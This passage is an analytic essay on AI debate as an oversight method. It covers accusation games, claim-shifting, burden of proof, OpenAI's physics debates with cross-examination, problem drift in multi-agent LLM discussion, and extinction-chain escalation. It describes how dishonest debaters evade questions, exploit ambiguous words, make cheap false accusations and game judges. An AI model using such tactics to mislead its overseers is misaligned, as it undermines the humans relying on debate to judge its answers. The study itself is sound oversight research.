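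Someone can also disapprove of an attack and still be swayed by it. Barnes, Johnston and colleagues (2018), in *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims*, measured the effect on belief directly. Participants rated scientific claims, such as that a chemical in a foot powder reduces the risk of some cancers, from 1 (strongly favour) to 6 (strongly oppose). The topics were invented or obscure so that nobody would have firm views. Some claims came with a sentence criticising the study or the scientist. The table shows how far each criticism moved the average rating towards opposition.

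| Criticism | 439 students | 199 adults |
|---|---|---|
| The study had a serious flaw, such as no control group | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| The scientist fabricated data in this study | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| The scientist fabricated data in an earlier study | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| The scientist had a financial conflict of interest | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| The scientist's degree came from a university with low standards | 0.07 | 0.07 |
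| Other researchers consider the scientist sloppy | 0.15 | 0.12 |

The first four criticisms had a clear effect, and the differences between them were not statistically significant. The last two had no significant effect. Barnes and colleagues had expected criticism of the evidence to do more damage than criticism of the person alone, but it did not. Mentioning that the scientist had taken money from the manufacturer worked about as well as showing that the study was flawed. Attacks on honesty and motives worked while attacks on competence did not, but the wording may explain part of the gap, because the fabrication had been established by an ethics committee and the sloppiness was only colleagues' opinion.

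The participants may have been reasoning sensibly. A scientist who has fabricated data once may well do it again, and people who know nothing about foot powder have little to go on except the source. A debate judge who can't read the archive is in much the same position. But the result gives a debater seeking a reward a reason to make accusations, since alleging a bad motive takes far less work than finding a real flaw. Expert judges may be harder to sway. Barnes and colleagues mention a study in which scientists thought a researcher's credibility depended much more on methods than on funding.

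In these experiments, nobody answered the criticism or criticized the critic in return. The experiments therefore measure the value of an accusation when only one side makes it, whereas a debater's opponent can always accuse back.

### A model of mutual accusation

Suppose one debater is honest and the other is not, and the judge must decide between them from their accusations alone. The honest debater usually has something to expose and accuses the other in 90% of debates. The dishonest one does so in 30%, independently of whether the honest one does. If only one debater accuses the other, the judge believes the accuser. If both do, or neither does, the judge guesses.

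The honest debater is the only accuser in 63% of debates (0.9 × 0.7) and the dishonest one in 3% (0.1 × 0.3). In the other 34%, the judge guesses and is right half the time. The judge is therefore right in 63% + 17% = 80% of debates. Believing a lone accuser is a good policy at this stage, because about 95% of lone accusers are honest.

The dishonest debater can exploit that policy. If it accuses every time, it is the only accuser in 10% of debates and faces a counter-accusation in the other 90%, of which it wins half. Its chance of winning rises from 20% to 55%. The honest debater's best response is to accuse every time as well, which raises its own chance from 45% to 50%. Neither then has a reason to stop, since a debater who stayed silent while the other accused would lose every time. In this degenerate equilibrium, both debaters always accuse, so accusations carry no information and the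 judge is right half the time. A judge who recognized this and ignored every accusation would do no better, having no other evidence to use.

Suppose now that each accusation must cite a particular passage, which the judge can look up. Half the time, this exposes the dishonest debater's accusation as false, and the judge rules against that debater. In the other half, the judge guesses. The judge is then right in 50% + 25% = 75% of debates. The dishonest debater still makes an accusation every time, because accusing wins 25% of debates and staying silent would win none. The check therefore restores half of the accuracy that the judge lost, but it does not prevent any false accusations.

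So accusations need to be checkable, even where nothing can deter them. A reader of this protocol's transcripts would see as much hostility with the check as without it, and could easily conclude that the check had failed.

Checks can make mistakes too. Suppose the check finds fault with a false accusation with probability c and with a true one with probability f, and the judge guesses whenever it faults both accusations or neither. When both debaters accuse, the judge's accuracy is then

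accuracy = 1/2 + (c − f)/2

With c at 0.5, accuracy falls from 75% to 65% if the check wrongly faults a fifth of true accusations. If it faults true and false accusations equally often, accuracy returns to 50%. Making the check stricter helps only if it adds more caught lies than false alarms.

The model's assumption that the judge has only accusations to go on is harsh. Suppose documents such as the payroll and the notice would lead the judge to the right answer 70% of the time. A judge who falls back on them instead of guessing is then right 70% of the time under mutual accusation, and 85% with the original check. These figures assume that the accusations leave the debaters enough turns to present the documents.

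### When the debater with the right answer lies

The model also assumes that the honest debater has the right answer. That assumption did not always hold in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, where people debated questions about science fiction stories that the judge had not read. One question concerned the relationship between Perat, a powerful official, and Evelyn, who dances for him while concealing her identity. The right answer was that Perat trusted Evelyn because she had fooled him. The debater defending the wrong answer argued that Perat could read her true thoughts and had manipulated her into shooting her own father. The debater defending the right answer replied that a different woman had fired the shot.

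That was a lie, and the opponent said so. The judge noted that the debaters were "accusing each other of lying" and asked for another round to resolve this with evidence. The judge's confidence in the right answer went from 50% to 35%, then to 75%, 33% and finally 1%. The judge ruled for the opponent, who by the end had produced quotations placing Evelyn on the balcony where the shooting happened. The liar could not show that any other woman had been there.

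Here the check on the accusation worked but led to a wrong verdict. The judge was probably right about who fired the shot, but that did not answer the question, because Evelyn could have shot her father and still have fooled Perat. In training, this verdict would have been a false rejection, penalising a debater with the correct answer for how it defended that answer.

An honest mistake can have the same result. In a debate about a story called "Jupiter's Joke", the debater with the right answer said that some stolen emeralds were hidden on Jupiter. The opponent quoted a passage placing them on Mars, and the debater admitted having read the story too quickly. The judge called this the second time the debater had been "caught in a flat-out lie", and felt comfortable voting for the other side on that ground alone. The judge's other reason was that the opponent's reading of the story seemed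 more sensible, but debaters who saw this verdict would still learn not to admit mistakes.

Such cases were uncommon. The researchers found an exposed falsehood by the debater with the right answer in 8% of the human debates that judges got wrong, or about two debates. They had dropped the rule that judges must vote against an exposed liar, partly because debaters with the right answer might make mistakes, but judges still usually turned against anyone caught in an obvious lie. The researchers expect this habit to become more useful as debaters improve. That is plausible for misreadings, which a stronger debater should make less often. It is less obvious for deliberate lies, since a debater rewarded for winning has a reason to lie whenever it expects to get away with it, whichever answer it defends.

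Krabbe's rules include a milder penalty than losing the debate. The party who made the improper move withdraws it and is charged for the time spent arguing about it, and then the original argument resumes. Under these rules, the debater in the story about Perat would have had to withdraw the claim about a second woman, but the judge would still have had to consider another of that debater's quotations, that Perat had accepted Evelyn "at her own face value".

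## Pinning down claims and standards that shift

Krabbe's penalty for an improper move works only if everyone can see which claim a debater has withdrawn, but debaters often change a claim without withdrawing anything. If Bob starts using "close" to mean that the mill stopped making money, as though he had meant that from the start, the judge may not notice that the debate is now about a different question.

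His demand for a dated photograph of working looms raises the standard Alice has to meet without changing his own claim. If she found one, he could ask how anyone knows the date is right. A protocol can deal with a changing claim by holding debaters to what they said, but with a rising standard, someone has to decide how much proof is enough, preferably before the debate starts.

### Retreating to a safer claim

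Changing a claim under pressure is usually called motte-and-bailey, a name that comes from *The Vacuity of Postmodernist Methodology* (Shackel, 2005), a polemical paper about postmodernist philosophers. A motte-and-bailey castle had a stone tower on a mound (the motte) surrounded by pleasant land (the bailey) protected only by a ditch. The owners lived in the bailey, retreated to the dark, damp tower when attackers pressed them hard, and came back out when the attackers gave up. In an argument, the bailey is the claim someone wants to make and the motte is the duller claim they can defend.

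The simplest version needs only an ambiguous sentence. Shackel's later post on the blog Practical Ethics gives the example "morality is socially constructed", which sounds like a radical claim that nothing is right or wrong apart from what a culture decides. When challenged, the speaker explains that "morality" meant our beliefs about right and wrong, which obviously depend partly on society.

Shackel thinks that pointing out the pattern is always fatal, because people who know the doctrine can then see it shifting back and forth. A debate judge is in a weaker position. The judge of the mill debate knows Bob's case only from the debate itself, and if Bob denies having changed it, the judge has to reread the transcript and work out what an earlier sentence meant.

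### When changing a claim is honest

Banning all changes to a claim would be a mistake. Krabbe (1999), in *The Problem of Retraction in Critical Discussion*, points out that a discussion can resolve a disagreement only if somebody gives up a claim or a doubt. Never giving way to a good argument is unreasonable, but so is accepting a premise, waiting for the other side to build an argument on it, and then questioning it.

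In one of Krabbe's examples, Peter says that the good skating weather will last, because John told him that the almanac says so. Olga asks what good an almanac is. Peter concedes that it may not be much good and points to the weather reports. If Olga then asks whether John can be trusted, she is attacking an argument that Peter has already abandoned. Under Krabbe's rule, a speaker who withdraws one reason also withdraws any others that depended on it or supported it. The speaker doesn't have to justify the withdrawal and can still defend the conclusion with separate evidence, but a speaker who withdraws the main thesis loses the discussion.

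Under this rule, Bob could admit that the newspaper notice covered only the weaving shed and still argue for 1971 from other documents. He could not redefine "close", because that would abandon his answer to the judge's question. A debater who corrects a claim says so and stops relying on the old version, whereas one who retreats to a motte returns to the stronger claim once it is no longer being challenged.

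Krabbe suggests making retraction "just a bit costly", so that people don't do it carelessly. The judge of the debate about "Jupiter's Joke" penalized it far more heavily, and the debater with the right answer lost partly for admitting a misreading. When the penalty is that heavy, a debater who has made a mistake does better to reinterpret it quietly than to admit it.

### How much proof is enough

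Argumentation theorists call the standard that each side must meet the burden of proof. Walton (1988), in *Burden of Proof*, defines it as an allocation that sets how strong an argument one side needs to persuade the other. The burden can shift without anyone noticing. In an old example, someone accuses a sportsman of cruelty for killing hares, and he asks why the critic eats harmless cattle. The critic now seems to need to defend eating meat, although the sportsman has not shown that eating meat and hunting for sport are comparable. Mirrored accusations can shift the burden in the same way.

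The burden also determines when missing evidence counts against a claim. Walton describes a customer who sues a dry cleaner over a lost dress but has no receipt. The judge rules for the cleaner because the customer had to prove she had left the dress there. In another of Walton's examples, the FBI investigates a man thoroughly and finds no evidence that he is a Soviet spy. We can reasonably conclude, at least provisionally, that he isn't one, because a thorough search would probably have found something if he were.

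Alice's failure to produce the photograph Bob demands is very weak evidence against her date, even though the demand sounds rigorous. Suppose that if the mill was still running in 1974, there is a 5% chance that the archive holds a dated photograph of its looms from that year, and that if the mill had closed, there is no chance. By Bayes' rule, a judge who thought the two dates equally likely and then learned that there was no photograph should lower their confidence in Alice's date from 50% to about 49%.

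Whether a debate needs a fixed standard depends on the kind of verdict required. *The Burden of Proof and Its Role in Argumentation* distinguishes law, where a court must make a practical decision, from discussions that aim only to make a claim more or less believable. In such discussions, it may not matter whether belief crosses a particular threshold. Similarly, a judge choosing between 1971 and 1974 only needs to decide which date has more support. The judge can also ask Bob whether his own answer would pass the test he set for Alice's. The judge can't ask this of a critic that offers no answer, and a critic rewarded for every rejection has an obvious reason to demand a complete proof.

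### Physics debates at OpenAI

The most detailed attempt to stop debaters from shifting their claims took place at OpenAI in the second half of 2019. *Writeup* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, 2020) describes it. (This is Beth Barnes, not the Barnes of the experiments on ad hominem attacks.) Two people who understood a physics problem debated it before someone who did not. One honestly defended the right answer, while the other defended a clearly worse answer by any means. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time, after at most ten minutes with the transcript.

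Most of the questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short problems that need little calculation but are easy to get wrong. One is whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. The researchers wanted questions that their debaters could reliably answer and explain, but that careful judges often got wrong. They had trouble with a question about slinkies because nobody on the team could find a convincing explanation for what the videos showed.

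At first the debaters took turns writing whatever they liked, in statements of up to 350 characters. The team planned to show the transcripts to online workers and compare their accuracy with that of people who had seen no argument, or only one side's explanation. The team worried that the workers were rushing, so it brought in better judges who could question the debaters. The debates still did not work reliably, even when very able and motivated judges spent about an hour on them.

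The dishonest debaters ignored questions, pretended to misunderstand them or complained that they were too vague to answer. In one debate about an iceberg, the honest side asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the ice were denser in some places than others. The dishonest side asked what "the density varying" meant and then added a question of its own. Debaters often ended up repeating slightly different versions of their best argument. A dishonest debater who set out the problem first could also divide it up in a misleading way and then say only true things within that framework, which left the honest debater attacking a framework someone else had chosen.

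In an interview with Filan (2021), Barnes argued that closer reading by the judges would not be enough. If two physicists each tell a layperson that the other has made a mistake, the layperson cannot tell which alleged mistake to investigate, even after understanding everything both have said. The debaters do know which one to investigate, so the rules need to draw on their knowledge.

### Narrowing the debate to one claim

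The team's answer was recursion, which means choosing one disputed claim and holding a new, smaller debate about it. Under the 2020 rules, a round went as follows:

1. Both debaters wrote an argument of two to four claims at the same time, in at most 250 characters.
2. Both then wrote objections to the other's argument, again at the same time and within 250 characters.
3. Each debater conceded or challenged every objection to their own argument.
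4. One challenged objection became the subject of the next round.

This continued until the debate reached a set depth or no challenged objections remained. The judge decided the last round, which was expected to be about something very narrow, and whoever won it won the whole debate. The judge was to assume that at least one debater never lied or misled, so good evidence that a debater had lied was enough to settle the verdict.

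These rules make evasion much harder because each round is about a single claim, so a debater can't change the subject. Someone still has to choose the claim, and the researchers let the dishonest debater do it to test the rules under bad conditions. Barnes later described a better arrangement to Filan, in which a debater gives up a small part of their score to choose the claim. An honest debater who knows where the flaw is can do this several times, because exposing the flaw will win the debate and recover the lost points. A dishonest debater who keeps steering towards claims that turn out to be true loses points each time and gains nothing. Without the penalty, that debater could steer every debate into a pointless side question and force a draw.

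Recursion does less to stop a debater from raising standards. Barnes and colleagues observed that a debater with a 10% chance of winning gains by making any objection that has a better than 10% chance of succeeding. The honest debater has reason to contest that objection only if contesting it offers a better chance of winning than conceding. A losing debater can therefore keep demanding further justification at little risk. Barnes and colleagues were also fairly sure that they had given judges the wrong instructions for interpreting conceded objections, since what a concession means depends on why debaters concede.

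### Words with two meanings

Once each round was about one short claim, the dishonest debaters began to exploit ambiguous words. In a debate about an iceberg containing a bubble of air, one of them argued that when the air escaped, the iceberg would sink lower and its displacement (the volume of water it pushes aside) would increase, so the water would spill over. If "the iceberg" means only the remaining ice, its displacement does increase, but that doesn't cause a spill. If it means the ice and the air together, an increase would cause a spill, but the displacement doesn't increase. The debater used whichever meaning protected the part of the argument under attack.

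This is a motte-and-bailey argument, and recursion makes it harder to spot because the judge concentrates on one part of the argument while the debater relies on the other meaning in another part. The honest debater could try to explain the trick, but this didn't work reliably within 250 characters. The judge couldn't simply rule against anyone who was ambiguous, because honest debaters were also ambiguous under the same limit. Longer statements can let critics win through sheer length. Kenton and colleagues found that a limit of up to 150 words prevented this but left critics less room to explain subtle errors.

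A debate about counting primes shows the trick in its simplest form. The dishonest debater claims that there are nine primes up to 20, when there are eight, and then that there are five up to 10, when there are four (2, 3, 5 and 7). To reach five, the debater claims that there are three primes up to 5 and two "between 5 and 10". The second count is correct only if "between" includes 5, which the first count already included.

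| Meaning of "between 5 and 10" | Are there two primes in this range? | Do the two ranges add up to the total? |
|---|---|---|
| **Includes 5** | Yes, 5 and 7 | No, 5 counts twice |
| **Excludes 5** | No, only 7 | Yes |

Either meaning makes one part of the argument false. If the honest debater challenges the count, the dishonest one says that the range includes 5. If the honest debater challenges the addition, the dishonest one says that the range excludes 5. When the honest debater has to choose which part to challenge before the word's meaning is fixed, the dishonest one can always pick the meaning that makes that part true.

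Here the honest debater could ask what "between" means before choosing. This doesn't work when a concept is too complicated to define in the space available, because answering one question still leaves many possible meanings.

### Questioning a saved copy

Barnes first considered making debaters write down in advance every claim they might need, but an argument can branch in too many directions. The team instead adopted cross-examination, an idea that came out of a conversation with a colleague, Chelsea Voss. When an AI debater makes a statement, the system saves a copy of the debater. The opponent can later ask that copy a question of up to 200 characters, and the copy has no record of what has happened since it was saved. The opponent may then quote the answer to the judge.

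In the primes debate, the honest side asks the copy to define "between 5 and 10" using the signs >, < and =. The copy doesn't know whether the count or the addition is under attack, so it can't choose the convenient meaning. In Barnes and colleagues' example, it defines the range as greater than 5 and up to 10. The honest debater then challenges the count, and the remaining question is whether that range contains one prime or two.

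A dishonest debater might try to avoid committing to one meaning by having its copies answer at random. The rules allowed a question to be asked around ten times, each time to a fresh copy that could not communicate with the others. If each copy chose between two meanings with equal probability, the chance that all ten would agree is 1 in 512, so the honest side would almost certainly have a contradiction to show the judge. If the copies usually gave the same answer, the honest side could attack the part of the argument that this answer made false.

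Cross-examination also extends the range of problems that debate can settle in theory. In the 2018 analogy, the judge could settle problems in PSPACE. Some longer computations have intermediate stages too large to describe in the transcript, so a liar can describe them vaguely and keep changing what the description means. Questioning saved copies has the same effect as making the liar commit to every detail at the start, which raises the limit to NEXP, a class that includes problems whose proofs are exponentially long. This result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. Real debaters may face an argument so long that neither can find its flaw.

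By 2021 Barnes believed that the new rules had fixed both evasion and ambiguity, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that free debate failed. Barnes and colleagues offered the theoretical result and several practical examples in which cross-examination seemed promising. They mostly debated among themselves and changed the rules as they found problems, and in at least one debate Barnes played both sides. This is a good way to discover tricks, but it does not show how often judges would reach the right verdict against an opponent with a strong incentive to find new ones.

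### How debaters could abuse cross-examination

People cannot save copies of themselves, so the team devised two substitutes. The first let a debater who got an unexpected answer return to the earlier round and replay the debate from there. This relied on good faith, since a losing debater could keep going back. In the second, which the team had not tested, each debater had a partner who waited outside. If Alice suspected that Bob had changed his meaning, Bob's partner would read the debate only up to the original statement and answer the same question as Bob. Alice's partner would then try to guess which answer came from Bob's partner, and a correct guess would win the debate for Alice.

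A reader commenting on the write-up noticed that a blind guess would be right half the time. A team with a 20% chance of convincing the judge could therefore raise its chances to 50% by making a baseless challenge, even if a wrong guess meant losing. A second reader thought this flaw was fatal and proposed using yes-or-no questions instead. The challenger would win if Bob and his partner gave different answers. The second reader acknowledged that the challenger could then ask something so obscure and irrelevant that two honest people might well disagree, such as whether a tree falling in an empty forest makes a sound. In the mill debate, Bob could ask whether a mill that ran one loom for one afternoon was "open" that day. Alice and her partner might give different answers even though neither had changed their view of when the mill closed.

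AI copies could have the same problem. Under the 2020 rules, the questioner could ask the same question about ten times and choose which answer to show the judge. If an honest debater's copies gave an awkward or careless answer 5% of the time, the chance of at least one such answer in ten would be about 40%. A judge who treated any inconsistency as proof of dishonesty would often punish the honest debater. Showing the judge all ten answers, or a count of how many agreed, would help the judge distinguish one slip from a real change in meaning.

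Another reader questioned the assumption that each debater knows everything the other knows. The honest side needs this assumption to predict the copies' answers, but two debaters built from one model might each focus on studying their own case. The reply was that the debaters could share internal computations as well as trained weights, though this was still uncertain.

More fundamentally, Barnes and colleagues suspected that the game has no equilibrium, because a debater needs to be unpredictable to its opponent, which is a copy of itself, but consistent with its own saved copies. They compared this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two, where all four players are identical, teammates lose if their moves differ, and no team can coordinate in secret. A predictable team loses to its opponents, but teammates who choose at random often fail to match. If debate with cross-examination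 is like this, training might never settle. That would be a problem for the safety case sketched by Buhl and colleagues, which relies on training reaching an approximate equilibrium.

### How language models lose track of a question

Language models can drift away from a question even when nobody gains by it. *Stay Focused* (Becker, Kaesberg and colleagues, 2025) studied "multi-agent debate", in which several models discuss a problem to find a better answer, with no opposing sides and no reward for winning. Three copies of Llama 3.1, an open model from 2024, took different expert roles and discussed a task for seven turns, voting on an answer after each turn. In 99% of cases they first agreed within two turns, so most of the discussion took place after they had an answer.

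The researchers scored the answer after every turn and subtracted the previous turn's score. They called a fall in the running total "problem drift" and counted a discussion as recovered if the answer returned to its earlier quality.

| Task | Discussions that drifted at some point | Of those, recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no questions needing several steps | 7% | 19% |
| Algebra problems | 8% | 39% |
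| Following detailed instructions | 21% | 45% |
| Summarizing news articles | 75% | 19% |
| Translation | 76% | 9% |

The high figures for summaries and translations are less alarming than they look, because the score for these tasks measured similarity to a reference text, so a series of small wording changes could count as drift. On questions with one right answer, drift was rarer but more serious, because the agents usually replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. On a set of difficult exam questions, 8.7% of answers were worse after seven turns than after one, and 4.0% were better.

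Eight people examined excerpts from 170 discussions that had drifted. The most common problem, in 60 of them, was a lack of progress, such as repetition or circular discussion. Agents gave poor feedback in 45, such as criticizing or agreeing too much, and strayed from the task or its instructions in 35. In one example, an agent playing an English teacher made a logical error and the others accepted it without question.

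An opponent with a reason to object might have caught that error. But debaters with assigned answers can't settle on a better one together, and unlike these agents, they gain from confusion. The agents could also see only the previous turn and the last agreed answer, which probably made it easier to lose track of the question. We therefore can't infer much from the study about how often trained debaters would shift their claims to win. It still suggests that a shifting claim is weak evidence of dishonesty, since models can change their claims without trying to mislead anyone.

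Drift is also hard to detect automatically. Becker and colleagues asked the same model to compare the answers from consecutive turns of the exam discussions and say whether drift had occurred. It caught 57% of real cases, but only 15% of its alarms were correct. When the researchers instead used the known answers to identify drift, redoing the affected turn reduced the number of drifting discussions from about 49 to 36 out of 373. A debate protocol won't have the known answers, and if it penalized debaters whenever a detector like this raised an alarm, most of its penalties would be mistaken.

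## Weighing arguments that escalate to extreme consequences

Debaters can also make the other side's claim look absurd, as when Bob says that Alice's use of the payroll implies that no building with a watchman has ever closed. This is a reductio ad absurdum, which refutes a position by showing that something false follows from it. Mathematicians often use such arguments, so a judge can't treat every absurd consequence as a trick.

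### When a reductio works

The proof that there is no largest prime number starts by supposing that there is one. Multiplying together all the primes up to it and adding one gives a number that none of those primes divides, because each leaves a remainder of one. That number must have a prime factor, so there is a larger prime, which contradicts the supposition. The proof works because every step is certain.

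Bob's argument works if Alice claimed that any mill that still pays someone must be open. Closed buildings can still employ watchmen, so that claim is false. But if she said only that the payroll makes 1974 more likely, Bob has refuted a claim she didn't make, because nothing absurd follows from hers.

This is the familiar straw man. Talisse and Aikin identified a second version in *Two Forms of the Straw Man* (2006). *How often do we (philosophy professors) commit the straw man fallacy?* (2008) describes it as choosing a weak opponent and so misrepresenting the overall state of the debate. A debater with only one opponent can do much the same by choosing that opponent's weakest argument. In an example from *Don't Feed The Trolls* (2014), someone gives several reasons for buying local food, and a critic rebuts the one about saving fuel and dismisses the whole movement as ludicrous. A rule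 that debaters must quote the exact claim they are attacking would expose Bob's exaggeration, but it wouldn't stop the critic of local food, who could quote the fuel argument word for word.

### Slippery slopes

A reductio can also reach its absurd conclusion gradually. *The Basic Slippery Slope Argument* (Walton, 2015) traces the slippery slope back to the logician Alfred Sidgwick, who in 1910 described the objection that one step would commit us to another until we reached something "plainly absurd or wrong". Walton thinks a true slippery slope needs a grey area with no obvious place to stop, and a loss of control once someone has entered it. Other warnings about bad results are ordinary arguments from negative consequences, such as opposing the legalization of cannabis because smoking it damages the lungs. The slippery-slope version is that legalizing cannabis would make people more relaxed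 about drugs in general, and they would eventually legalize cocaine.

Either kind of argument can be reasonable. Walton (1992) argued that a slippery slope argument can properly shift the burden of proof. In his later paper, he warns that merely calling an argument a slippery slope can put the other side on the defensive, so a debater could use the label as another accusation that takes little effort to make.

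Corner, Hahn and Oaksford (2006), in *The Slippery Slope Argument*, tested what makes these arguments convincing. Sixty psychology students each rated four arguments from 0 to 10. The researchers varied how likely the feared outcome seemed and how bad it was. Both affected the ratings, as they should under decision theory. Ratings for a likely but moderately bad outcome did not differ significantly from ratings for an unlikely but very bad one. A debater might therefore compensate for a weak chain of reasoning by claiming a worse outcome. However, the students heard no replies to the arguments, and the outcomes were far less severe than extinction.

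Some evidence suggests that audiences reward slippery slope arguments outside the laboratory. PsyPost's *Conservatives are more prone to slippery slope thinking* reports an analysis of over 57,000 comments from political forums on Reddit, where comments that used this reasoning tended to get more upvotes. Readers may simply have upvoted opinions they agreed with.

### How ordinary policies came to end in extinction

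In American policy debate, a contest for school and university students, one team proposes a plan and the other opposes it. Each team reads out quotations from published sources to support the steps of its argument, and the final harm or benefit is called the "impact". Harrison, writing for the debate-training site Ethos Debate, describes a typical chain in which a plan reduces political support for the government, so a trade deal fails, causing a recession that leads China to challenge the United States and ends in nuclear war. Another post on the site describes a team using the same kind of argument against a plan to help China with a jellyfish problem. In 2000 the debate scholar David Berube criticized such long causal chains as "mini-max reasoning".

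CEDA's *Impacts*, a teaching text from the Cross Examination Debate Association, explains how claiming extinction became normal. Once nuclear war was possible, teams realized that no harm could be larger than extinction, so they could win on size alone by claiming it. Claiming extinction was the safer choice whatever the opponents did, because it outweighed any smaller harm and kept a team from losing on size if the opponents claimed extinction too. Accusing is the safer choice for the same reason in the model of mutual accusation. For example, an argument about North Korean nuclear weapons could not outweigh one about war between the United States and Russia unless it also ended in extinction.

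CEDA partly defends this. Comparing two routes to extinction is easier than comparing a nuclear war with, say, a loss of meaning in life. Once both sides claim the same final harm, the judge can ignore its size and ask which causal chain is more likely, so the equilibrium need not be degenerate. But CEDA also says that debaters discuss some important harms far less than they should because those harms don't end in extinction.

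Judges don't always ask which chain is more likely. In *Is It More Important to Protect Rights or Avert War?*, a column for debaters from around 2000, Cheshier complains that they often compare the final harms "as if either side were winning them in totality". CEDA's advice similarly encourages thinking of the judge as a calculator, who counts an unrebutted extinction claim as 100% and ranks it above one that a weak rebuttal has reduced to 99%. A judge can thus treat a speculative claim as certain because the other team ran out of time to answer it.

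Many debaters justified giving extinction priority with a passage from Jonathan Schell's *The Fate of the Earth* (1982). Because extinction would also eliminate every future generation, Schell treated the stake as infinite and argued that "a fraction of infinity is still infinity". Cheshier points out that, taken literally, this makes a 1% chance of nuclear war as bad as a 99% chance. The same reasoning would also paralyse anyone deciding which shoe to put on first, since either choice might change the risk very slightly. Schell himself denied that preventing extinction would justify every possible action.

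Judges of competitive debate may also have a different job from judges in AI oversight. In *The Layne Kirshon Hypothetical*, Batterman imagines a debate in which one team argues that its plan will cause nuclear war, the other argues that the plan will prevent one, and neither says whether war is bad. The judge concludes that the plan will cause war. Batterman would vote for the plan, as would most people who replied, because both teams had treated causing a war as a reason to adopt it. This may be fair in a contest, but it would be a terrible way to choose a policy.

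### Multiplying the steps

Suppose Alice defends a road-safety plan that will certainly save 10,000 lives. Bob replies with the five steps in Harrison's example, ending in a war that kills all 8 billion people on Earth. If each step has a 50% chance of following from the one before, the whole chain has a probability of 0.5⁵, or about 3.1%. Bob wins easily because his argument implies about 250 million expected deaths.

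| Chance of each step | Chance of all five | Expected deaths | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **50%** | 3.1% | 250 million | Reject the plan |
| **20%** | 0.032% | 2.6 million | Reject the plan |
| **10%** | 0.001% | 80,000 | Reject the plan |
| **5%** | 0.00003% | 2,500 | Adopt the plan |

The verdict changes when the chance of each step is about 6.6%. To decide correctly, the judge would have to know whether that chance was closer to 5% or 10%, and nobody can be that precise about whether a failed trade deal will cause a recession. The quotations debaters read out don't help much, since most contain only claims that something "could" or "may" happen.

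The multiplication also assumes that each probability takes the earlier steps into account. Harrison complains that debaters judge each link on its own. Governments would see relations getting worse and might turn to diplomacy. The estimated chance that a confrontation leads to war should therefore account for the several opportunities leaders have already had to prevent it.

A fixed rule for weighing harms doesn't solve the problem. CEDA describes a debate in which one side's plan has a 1% chance of preventing a nuclear terrorist attack that would certainly cause extinction. The other side warns that the plan will certainly spread nuclear weapons, which would have a 1% chance of causing extinction. A judge who puts the size of a harm first votes for the plan, and one who puts probability first votes against it. Yet the two sides are tied, because the overall risk is 1% either way.

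### What coaches and judges propose

A judge on The 3NR, a policy debate blog, recommends giving almost every final harm at most a 25% chance of following, even when nobody has disputed it. This should encourage debaters to argue about whether the plan would set off the chain at all, the part most closely related to the topic. But it does little to change the result, since halving the chance of the last step in Bob's chain from 50% to 25% would still leave 125 million expected deaths.

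The same judge's tactical advice is more useful for AI debate. If Bob lists ten disastrous consequences of a recession, Alice should ignore them and argue that her plan won't cause a recession. One good answer near the start of the chain deals with all ten, while answering each separately would use up her time. A reader of The 3NR adds that a debater who disputes only the final harm has in effect accepted every step before it, which can make the disaster look more likely than it should.

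Harrison would go further and have judges treat far-fetched chains as having a probability of basically zero. Ethos Debate's *Revisiting Nuclear War Part 1* suggests tests for identifying them, such as how many separate sources the argument needs (three or four is generally too many), whether those sources are about the plan, and whether any of the steps has happened before. Harrison also argues from the fact that decades of ordinary policymaking have not led to nuclear war.

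History is strong evidence against a claimed 3% risk of war. If ordinary policies carried that much risk, the chance of getting through 200 of them without a war would be only about 0.2%. But any chance above one in 800,000 is enough to outweigh 10,000 lives, and there have not been nearly enough policies to rule out a risk that small. A judge who rounds such risks down to zero is choosing to ignore them, which may be a sensible way to deal with invented chains of events but would also dismiss a real and unusual danger.

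Harrison also suggests answering an unlikely disaster with an equally unlikely rescue. In the jellyfish debate, the team proposing the plan could have said that cooperation would improve relations with China and so make war less likely. If the judge has no reason to think either effect is larger, the two cancel out and the plan's ordinary benefits decide the debate. But in the road-safety example, a difference of one in 800,000 between the two effects would change the verdict, so Bob only has to persuade the judge that the effect he argues for is very slightly larger.

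Some judges reject the arithmetic. The 3NR's comments quote Tripp Rebrovick, of Harvard debate, who objects to putting percentages on debate arguments and thinks that a plan either sets off a chain or doesn't. On this view, a strong enough rebuttal defeats the argument completely, leaving no small risk for the judge to multiply by 8 billion. The drawback is that several weak steps could each pass as more likely than not, even when the whole chain is unlikely. Five steps at 60% would all pass, but together they have only about an 8% chance.

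### Rising confidence in language models

The closest evidence about AI debaters is about their confidence. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, ran three-round debates on six policy motions with ten models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini. After writing each speech, the model bet from 0 to 100 on its chance of winning. Since only one side can win, the two sides' chances should average 50%.

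| Setting | Average bet after first speech | Average bet after last speech |
|---|---|---|
| **Two different models** | 72.9% | 83.3% |
| **Two copies of one model** | 64.1% | 75.2% |
| **Two copies that can see each other's bets** | 63.5% | 74.2% |
| **Two copies told that their chance is exactly 50%** | 50.0% | 57.1% |

In 61.7% of the debates between different models, both sides finished by putting their chances of winning at 75% or more. Reading each other's earlier speeches had not made them more cautious. Asking the models to consider why their opponent might win reduced the average rise in confidence to about 3 percentage points. People are overconfident too. Prasad and Nguyen cite a study in which college debaters put their chances at 65% on average, though their estimates varied much more.

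A debater who expects to win has less reason to concede a point or soften a prediction, so rising confidence might lead to more extreme claims. Prasad and Nguyen did not measure this. Their models bet on winning, and a model could become surer of victory without predicting worse consequences. They also could not say whether overconfident models misled the judge, because their AI judges disagreed with each other and sometimes gave different verdicts on the same debate. The models had not been trained to debate, and such training may affect both their language and their confidence. Prasad and Nguyen mention work by Rivera and colleagues on escalation by language models in military and diplomatic decisions, but that work concerns the actions models choose, not the consequences they attribute to an opponent's argument.

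Models can supply the steps. *Assessing LLM Reasoning Through Implicit Causal Chain Discovery in Climate Discourse* (2025) took pairs of causes and effects from arguments about climate change and asked nine models to fill in the steps between them. The models were generally consistent and confident about the connections, but relied mainly on association rather than genuine causal reasoning. They also differed in how many steps they gave, which matters if a judge gives every step the same default probability. At 50% a step, Bob's chain implies a billion expected deaths if he tells it in three steps, and about 8 million if he tells it in ten.

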